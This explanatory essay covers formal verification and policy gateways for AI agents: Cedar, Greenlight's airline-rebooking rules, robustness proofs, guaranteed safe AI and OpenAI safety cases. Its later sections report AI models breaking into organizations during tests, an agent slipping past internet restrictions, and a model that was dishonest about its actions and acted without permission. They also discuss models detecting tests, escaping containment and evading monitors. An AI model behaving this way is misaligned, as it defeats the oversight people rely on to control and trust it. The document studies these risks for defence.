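*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the three parts of such a policy. The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`, and here it is `forbid`. The scope, in round brackets, specifies who is acting (the principal), what they are doing (the action) and what they are doing it to (the resource). Here it covers every principal and resource but only one action, refunds. The condition, in curly brackets, limits the rule to large amounts.

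AWS designed Cedar so that a solver can analyse it. The translation from Cedar into logic is sound, complete (every violation the analysis reports can occur in the policies) and decidable (a solver can always reach an answer in principle). SLAM could not guarantee this for Windows drivers. An engineer can compare an old set of policies with a new one, as with the thumbnail program's policies, and *Cedar* (2024) gives this use as an example.

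If a policy causes an error when Cedar evaluates it, Cedar ignores that policy. For example, if a faulty tool call leaves out the refund amount, Cedar can't compare it with 1,000, so it ignores the rule above. The refund then goes through if another rule permits refunds in general. It is safer if the only rule permitting refunds applies to amounts up to $1,000, because an error then leaves the call without the permission it needs. Cedar also comes with a validator that helps policy writers avoid mistakes before they use a policy.

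### Two airline rules that conflict

AWS released Greenlight as a preview in December 2026. It automates more of the rule writing. A team chooses materials such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. A solver then looks for conflicts. Help Net Security reports that, before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an isolated environment for running agents. By default, an agent can use only the tools and network addresses that the team has allowed. DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak* reports that Greenlight uses a new rule language, Dogwood.

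Garman introduced Greenlight with the example of a family of four, two parents and two small children, who have to rebook a flight. Suppose the airline's agent must follow these two invented rules, which come from different departments:

- Everyone on a booking must travel on the same flight.
- Passengers must go on the first flight that has a free seat.

Two flights remain that day, at 9:00 and 11:00. Let n be the number of people on the booking, and free(f) the number of free seats on flight f. The rules conflict if one of the flights has room for everyone but neither flight satisfies both rules. This happens when:

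free(9:00) ≥ 1 ∧ free(9:00) < n ∧ free(11:00) ≥ n

A solver can find a case where n = 4, with two free seats at 9:00 and six at 11:00. The first rule excludes the 9:00 flight and the second excludes the 11:00 flight, so the rules are safe but useless, because the gateway would block every rebooking.

The solver can't determine which department should change its rule. Suppose the airline changes the second rule to require rebooking on the first flight with enough seats for everyone on the booking. The solver then finds no conflict as long as such a flight exists. If none exists, the gateway still blocks every rebooking, and a person has to decide whether to split the group across flights.

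### Three permitted calls that separate a family

Under the corrected rules, the agent should put the whole family on the 11:00 flight. But it also has a tool for splitting a booking in two, which the airline permits because friends who travel together sometimes change their plans separately. An agent with instructions to get people moving as early as possible could make these calls:

| Call | Free seats beforehand | Why the gateway permits it |
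|---|---|---|
| Split the booking into one for the parents and one for the children | 2 at 9:00, 6 at 11:00 | The airline permits splitting |
| Move the parents to the 9:00 flight | 2 at 9:00, 6 at 11:00 | It is the first flight with room for both parents |
| Move the children to the 11:00 flight | 0 at 9:00, 6 at 11:00 | It is now the first flight with room for both children |

Every call follows both rules, but the parents still leave two hours before their infant, because the rules protect only people who share a booking and the first call changed who shares one.

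To discover this in advance, someone has to state what must never happen, such as a small child flying without an adult from the original booking. A solver can then search the possible combinations of calls for one that causes it. Greenlight does this kind of search, and *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that it looks for combinations of permissions that could allow unintended actions. Greenlight could find the three calls above only if its model included the splitting tool and recorded who had been on the original booking.

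The airline could then forbid the agent to split bookings that include small children. If a broader rule required parents and children to be on the same flight at every moment, an agent that moved the parents in one call and the children a second later would break it partway through a valid rebooking. To avoid this, the airline would have to move the family in a single call or apply the rule only at the end.

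A gateway can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act. Garman also wanted the family's paid bags to follow them to the new flight. The gateway could refuse to let the agent close the case until it has transferred the bags, but this doesn't help if the agent gives up before trying to close the case. Bice's own example of a rule is that an airline must never leave a passenger stranded. Blocking calls can't guarantee this, because an agent can leave a passenger stranded by doing nothing. The rule is partly a liveness property (something must eventually happen), and a gateway that only blocks calls can enforce only safety properties (something must never happen).

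### What a proof about an agent covers

If Greenlight's search finds no violation, it has proved that no sequence of permitted calls in the model breaks the stated rule. Bice accepts that such a proof holds only for the policies and system that the organization has specified and modelled. According to ITWeb, Garman went further and said the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" or any way for an agent to break a specified rule. The claim that an agent cannot break a rule is reasonable if the model is accurate and every action goes through the gateway. But "no chance of misinterpretation" is too strong, because a language model drafts the rules and can misread the company's documents. As TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi* points out, the proof does not show that the rule was translated correctly.

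Translating a rule correctly does not help if the rule itself is bad. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* notes that mathematical enforcement cannot make up for incomplete policies or wrongly defined permissions. In the airline example, the departments approved both booking rules, but neither department had thought about splitting bookings.

The facts the gateway receives may also be false. If the booking system lists the infant as an adult, the gateway will apply the rule about children correctly and still let the infant fly alone. The risk is greater when the agent supplies the facts. Suppose a company allows refunds above $1,000 only if the airline cancelled the flight, and the tool call has a field for the reason. If the agent wrongly enters "cancelled by airline", the gateway will allow the refund. The gateway should instead take the reason from the airline's flight records, which the agent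 can't change.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent has no way around the gateway, such as a password that lets it log in to the payment system directly. An assumption like this can fail even when the logic is sound. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its AI models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

### An error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps

Garman used a calculation to explain why companies need something like Greenlight. According to ITWeb, he said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps gives a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher:

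0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* gives the figure as about 37% and adds the necessary assumption that each step has the same independent chance of error. TecnoAndroid reports the 35% as the share of complex tasks that agents really complete without error, but the figure is calculated from a hypothetical error rate.

How often an agent completes a task without error depends heavily on whether its errors are independent across steps. An agent that handles 99% of its tasks perfectly, but misunderstands the other 1% and gets a tenth of the steps in those tasks wrong, has an average error rate of 0.1% per step. If errors occurred independently at that same rate, the agent would complete fewer long tasks without error. An agent may also notice and correct some of its mistakes.

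If the errors are independent, as Garman assumed, the benefit of a gateway depends on how many of them break a rule:

| Share of errors that the rules block | Chance that no error gets through in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

These figures overstate how often the agent succeeds, because blocking a wrong call doesn't complete the task. They also show that the rules have to cover nearly all of an agent's likely mistakes before a company can safely let it run a long task unsupervised. Some mistakes, such as choosing a legal but inconvenient connection, may not break any written rule.

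The usual alternative is to have a person approve each step. DonanımHaber notes that constant requests for approval can tire employees, and Bice says the practice scales poorly. He calculates that an airline with 100,000 booking changes a day and a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers a day. A gateway that blocks half of the harmful changes would help such an airline, but blocking half would be far from enough for the 1,000-step task in Garman's example.

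### Checking what a chatbot tells customers

AWS had already applied solvers to the output of language models. In December 2024 it released a preview of Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's rules. PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations* describes a case where such a check might have helped. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could pay full price and later claim part of it back as a bereavement discount. When the airline refused to pay, he sued and won.

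The checks have two steps, according to HKU SPACE's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an AWS guide. The first translates the question and answer into values for a list of variables, and the second applies the formal rules to those values. Suppose an airline gives the discount exactly when a bereaved passenger applies before buying the ticket:

discount ↔ (bereaved ∧ applied_before_purchase)

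If a bereaved passenger has already bought a ticket and the chatbot promises the discount, the translation is bereaved = true, applied_before_purchase = false and discount = true. These values contradict the rule, so the finding is INVALID. If the passenger hasn't said whether she has bought a ticket, the promise could be right or wrong, and the finding is SATISFIABLE.

Now suppose she writes, "I've got my flight sorted, can I still have the discount?" She means that she has paid, but the translation step interprets this as having chosen a flight and sets applied_before_purchase to true. The chatbot's promise now follows from the rule, so the finding is VALID. The customer gets the wrong answer even though the solver made no mistake. A separate finding, TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, covers unclear wording, but it helps only if the system detects the ambiguity.

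Tool calls largely avoid this problem. A call such as `refund(customer: 518, amount: 1200)` already gives each variable a value, so the gateway does not have to translate it. With Greenlight, the company still translates its rules from ordinary language, but it does this before using them, and people can review and test the result. A chatbot needs a new translation for every conversation, and no one reviews it before the customer reads the answer.

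AWS has become more careful in describing these checks. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. The general release announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gave a percentage in its title instead. *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". If the solver's logic is sound, the remaining errors must come from the translation or the rules.

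Taken literally, the 2026 wording also omits the most important number, which is how many wrong answers the checker approves. A checker that approved everything would detect 100% of correct responses. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. A checker that detects 99% of the right answers approves 891 of them. If it also approves 20 of the 100 wrong answers, about one in 46 approved answers is wrong.

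The 99% is AWS's own figure. To test it, an outsider would need questions from real customers, including vague ones, with answers that experts had already judged, and would have to count wrongly approved answers separately. ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* includes outside opinion but no outside tests. Peter van der Putten, who heads the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, told ITPro that the checks could be very useful in narrow areas with known rules but were no "silver bullet". He also wondered why a company wouldn't simply give the rules to the chatbot, though he could see reasons to want a separate check. Cook told Nihill, in *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, that a travel or finance chatbot could also supply an independently checkable record of why its decision was right.

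### How far access control is a precedent

AWS presents Greenlight as a continuation of its work on access policies, and the two are technically very similar. In both, each request must pass a single checkpoint, which permits or refuses it under rules that a solver can analyse. The checkpoint is also a stable interface, so a company can replace the language model in its agent every few months and keep the same rules, because a request for a $1,200 refund reaches the checkpoint in the same form whichever model proposed it.

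The rules themselves are much less alike. AWS could check whether outsiders can read a customer's data, a question that applies to all its storage customers and that nearly everyone understands the same way. No similar question covers how airlines should rebook families. Bice says that business rules differ from firm to firm, and that legal, financial and other teams within a firm can have contradictory requirements. Cook had described reaching agreement as one of the biggest challenges even for AWS's own access policies. Business rules for agents often lack broad agreement and stability, two of Dodds's five marks of a specifiable system.

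LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages and plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. When a policy changes, someone has to update the corresponding rule. Greenlight can propose updates from records of agents' recent actions, but those records include the agents' mistakes. If an airline's agents had been splitting up families for a month, a rule drafted from their behaviour might permit it, and the person approving the update would have to notice the mistake.

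AWS has made rules much faster to write. One of its directors, Mike Miller, told PYMNTS that automated reasoning used to take an "army" of scientists and engineers a year or more to deploy. *Prove It, Part 3* (Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) claims that a team can now go from a compliance document to working checks in 30 minutes. That may be true for a clear document that everyone accepts, but the 30 minutes can't include the time two departments need to settle a conflict like the one between the airline's rules. When Computertrends asked how long companies need to turn their policies into rules, Bice declined to give a general estimate.

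Access control is therefore a good precedent for simple limits that a company can state in terms of a single call, such as a cap on refunds or a ban on deleting live databases. Many companies want the same limits and seldom change them. Rules from public regulations are also promising, because many firms must follow the same ones. Millward cites a report by the research firm IDC, which sees an opportunity for AWS's partners to build packs of rules for regulated industries, so that firms in those industries could share the cost of writing them. Access control is a much weaker precedent for rebooking Garman's family, which depends on many preferences and exceptions that an experienced employee may never have written down. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight for such rebookings, but as of December 2026 neither company had reported any results from passengers' flights.

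## Guarantees about the AI model itself

A gateway protects a company only from actions that pass through it and break a written rule. Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee about the whole AI system, and they cite verified software and engineering standards as evidence that one is possible. They face a difficulty that AWS did not face with its own code, because no engineer writes the numbers that determine what a language model does. AWS's engineers could write their authorization engine in a language designed for proofs.

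### A robustness proof for two pixels

Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models. The usual example is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer:

for all x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then answer(x′) = answer(x)

Here x is a picture, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x′ is an altered picture, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

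Suppose a made-up network looks at two pixels with brightness a and b, each between 0 and 1. It answers "day" if the following score is above zero, and "night" otherwise:

score = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b) − 0.3

For a picture with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the answer is "day". A verifier can prove that changes of up to 0.1 can't alter the answer by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. The value of a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The first "max" is therefore at least 0.9 and the second at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3, and every altered picture still gets the answer "day".

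For changes of up to 0.2, the same method gives a lowest score of 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.1, which proves nothing. This estimate is too pessimistic because it combines a = 0.4 in one term with a = 0.8 in the other. The verifier can correct it by treating two cases separately:

- If a ≥ b, the score is 2b − 0.3, which is at least 0.3.
- If a < b, the score is a + b − 0.3, which is at least 0.4.

The network is robust in both cases. But each "max" that could return either of its inputs can double the number of cases to check, so forty of them could produce more than a trillion. Good tools avoid most of this work.

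Research groups compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The largest networks in recent rounds had roughly 140 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most had far fewer. Language models are much larger. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library, argues that even a very small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof is irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Harrison's proofs at Intel had to bound the rounding errors in a single division, while a language model does billions of calculations to produce one word.

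Robustness is also a modest guarantee. A network that answers "day" to every picture is perfectly robust.

### Why "does no harm" has no such formula

The robustness formula involves only pixels and answers, both of which the verifier can calculate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) distinguishes properties that relate a system's inputs to its outputs from properties that relate its inputs to outcomes in the world. A rule against harm is of the second kind, because harm happens to people outside the computer.

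One example is a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. "Take two tablets" could help one person and poison another who has already taken six. To prove that the advice is harmless, a verifier would need a formal description of medicines, the human body and what the person did earlier that day. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. Someone would have to identify its beliefs among the billions of numbers that make up the model, and the chatbot could still recommend a dangerous dose without violating the requirement if it wrongly believed the dose was safe.

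Some narrow properties are easy to state. For example, a developer can specify that a model's output never contains a certain word, and a simple filter can enforce this without any proof about the model. The properties people most want from a general-purpose AI system, such as never giving harmful advice, are much harder to state.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to add the missing description of the world. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The table applies them to an invented delivery robot that moves at one metre per second:

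| Component | Purpose | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | The robot reacts within half a second and slows by 2 metres per second every second. People approach at up to 2 metres per second. |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The robot never touches a person while it is moving. |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Proves that the robot is safe if it starts to react when someone is 3 metres away. |

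The robot needs half a second to react and half a second to brake. It travels 0.75 metres in that time, and the person covers at most 2 metres, so a gap of 2.75 metres is enough.

This world model allows any approach speed up to a limit rather than predicting what people will do. The proof covers all of those speeds, much as a TLA+ model lets a machine crash at any moment. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which may be impossible to predict with a model that people can also understand. If the model allows too much, however, the verifier will find almost no action safe.

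The verifier doesn't have to deliver an absolute proof. It can instead give an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, and that limit can take account of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the world model is wrong in 0.1% of steps, the chance that it is right in all of 1,000 steps is only 37%. Garman used the same calculation for agents' mistakes. For a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps, the model could be wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps. Even a flawless proof therefore adds little if the world model is only fairly accurate.

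People can write world models by hand for well-understood systems such as aircraft controllers. For more complicated systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could write the models as readable programs for experts to audit. A far more ambitious option is to prove that a model is consistent with the laws of physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues find support in other branches of engineering. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They also note that engineers routinely write formal specifications for robots, drones and the software in medical devices. These examples show that calculations can make physical systems much safer, but each system has a limited job. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as an AI system's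 uses become more general.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, supports this approach through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme funds research on "gatekeepers" that would check an AI system's proposals against a mathematical model before anyone acts on them. Intended uses include well-defined problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Success there would be valuable, but a grid has measurable quantities and known limits, unlike a conversation with a chatbot.

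### Replacing the network with proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs strong enough to withstand an AI system more intelligent than any person. They don't expect to verify a language model directly, because its inner workings look "far too messy". They would use neural networks to learn and ordinary programs to act:

1. A neural network learns how to perform a task.
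2. AI turns what the network has learned into an ordinary program and writes a proof that the program meets a specification.
3. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run the program if the check fails.

Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with such a proof. AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would remain responsible for the specification and the checker. The checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for general mathematics. They would extend this principle to drones, factories and machines that make DNA, each of which would require a proof before acting.

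As evidence that this can work, they cite existing verified software, including seL4 (which they say took "gargantuan effort"), the language Dafny, and the solvers that chip designers were using routinely by 2000. These examples show that people can prove important properties of real programs and circuits. But seL4's developers could state what a kernel should do, and they wrote the kernel so that they could verify it, rather than extracting it from a trained network.

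Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon find proofs much faster than people do. There has been considerable progress since then, although the best agent in *Vero* still failed on 16 of 43 software projects. There is much less evidence that a large network can be turned into a readable program, and the strongest AI systems are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI system might have to be as capable as a person before it could explain all its own knowledge as code, in which case the method could arrive too late.

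They also argue that proof is the only reliable protection. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that the axioms allow. They conclude that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI system might find it. However, a proof may exist that nobody has found, and it may be too long for anyone to find. The lack of a known proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system has a flaw. The theorem also doesn't show that the axioms describe the real machine.

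### Proofs about symbols and events in the world

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a wet floor, where it brakes only half as hard. It now needs 4 metres to avoid a person walking towards it, but it still starts to react at 3 metres. The robot can therefore hit someone even though the proof remains valid.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, bases his main objection on this gap. He compares the proposals with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the code, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk.

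His other objections concern particular parts of the proposals:

- **The model:** A proof that a new virus is harmless would require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.
- **The data:** Even a perfect model needs to know the state of the body at the start. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google's researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes.
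- **The help from AI:** Experts have already spent decades on these problems, so AI systems at the level of human experts may not solve them quickly. Systems far beyond that level might, but they would already be dangerous.
- **The check:** A buyer can check the logic of a proof about a DNA machine but can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out.

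Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes those assumptions visible. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, because tests also assume that future conditions will resemble past ones. But it doesn't justify more confidence in a guarantee than the world model deserves. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model is accurate. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

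They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. That doesn't clearly follow, because the system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's knowledge could also remain in a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Part of the dispute is about what the proposals require. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds criticize the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied online that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the DNA synthesis machine produces nothing else. But their paper says that AI would not produce biological designs unless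 they were "provably safe for humans", so the critics had reason to read it as they did.

The simpler version is much more plausible. It resembles a gateway that permits only approved tool calls, and it requires no simulation of a human body. But it relies on the board to judge which sequences are harmful. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the proof will still hold.

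### A tool inside a loop

Some supporters of verification would avoid the risks of agents by building only tools, AI systems that answer questions and take no action themselves. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this arrangement is unstable, because anyone can connect a tool to a robot with a few lines of code:

```
repeat:
  action = tool("What should the robot do next?")
  robot.do(action)
```

The tool still only answers questions, but the tool and the loop together are an agent. Even if its developers have proved that each answer is a valid instruction for the robot, that doesn't show that a thousand instructions in a row are safe, just as three calls that are each permitted could together separate a family. Companies would have an incentive to add the loop if it saved them work.

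Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary code will match neural networks at the tasks networks do best, though he is glad to use it where it can. He supports verified software as one part of AI safety and objects mainly to papers that claim it could replace the other parts.

Omohundro accepts that a tool can easily become an agent, and that proofs about the internals of a large language model are unlikely to be practical. He concludes that the protection has to surround the AI system. An untrusted AI could propose an action together with a proof that the action meets a specification, and a simple checker would allow the action only if the proof was valid. Whether the AI was a tool or an agent would then matter much less.

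He also thinks critics underestimate how conditions are changing. Engineers have managed without proofs because skilled attackers are rare and testing catches most ordinary faults. Powerful AI could search every system for the unusual input that breaks it, which would make unproven systems much more dangerous. The same progress in AI would also make proofs far easier to produce.

This is a strong argument for verifying software that attackers can reach. The secunet project, where AI produced an encryption method about 40 times as fast as a junior developer, supports the claim about cost. The argument is weaker as a reply to Dickson, because a more dangerous attacker does not make a model of the human body more accurate. Omohundro notes that engineers build reliable bridges by following design rules, and that a proof checker could confirm that an AI's design follows them. But those rules are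 meant for designers who want the bridge to stand, so a hostile AI could look for a design that follows every rule and still collapses.

The checker also protects only the systems that people connect to it. An AI system could avoid having to prove anything by copying itself to an unprotected computer. Omohundro therefore wants to rebuild much of the world's infrastructure around proofs, which would require cooperation on a scale AWS never needed for its own cloud.

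### OpenAI's safety cases

AI developers mostly rely on a different kind of assurance, the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The argument can include proofs, but it can also rely on tests, records and expert judgement.

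OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of September 2026, applies the idea to the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they have three main parts:

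| Part | What OpenAI recommends | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Review training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether they notice that they are being tested | A model behaves well only in situations that resemble the tests |
| Containment | Run models in sealed environments, and have advanced models try to break out of them | The attempts miss a way out |
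| Monitoring | Watch models' actions live, alert a person and automatically pause a run before it does harm | The monitor doesn't recognize a harmful action |

The last column lists gaps that any such evidence could have. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the first, arguing that tests can't easily rule out that a model recognizes when it is being tested and behaves differently.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also covers decisions by people, describing requirements for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version. The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Tests were enough to reveal these faults, but they could not have proved that a model had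 none.

By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also believes that developers should train such models without live internet access. The company combines several layers of protection so that one can limit the damage if another fails.

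The value of those layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose containment fails in one run in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 10,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding, so the true risk could be much closer to one in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues describe multiplying failure rates in this way, when the failures are independent, as a standard method in safety engineering.

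Formal methods can strengthen individual parts of such an argument. A proof that software keeps virtual machines apart, like AWS's proof for its Nitro Isolation Engine, would be good evidence about containment, but it would not cover a badly configured network around those machines. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. A proof about the virtual machine would have prevented this only if the gap had been in the part the proof covered.

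Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would help outsiders judge the safeguards, because a count of only successful escapes doesn't show whether models rarely try to escape or often try and fail.
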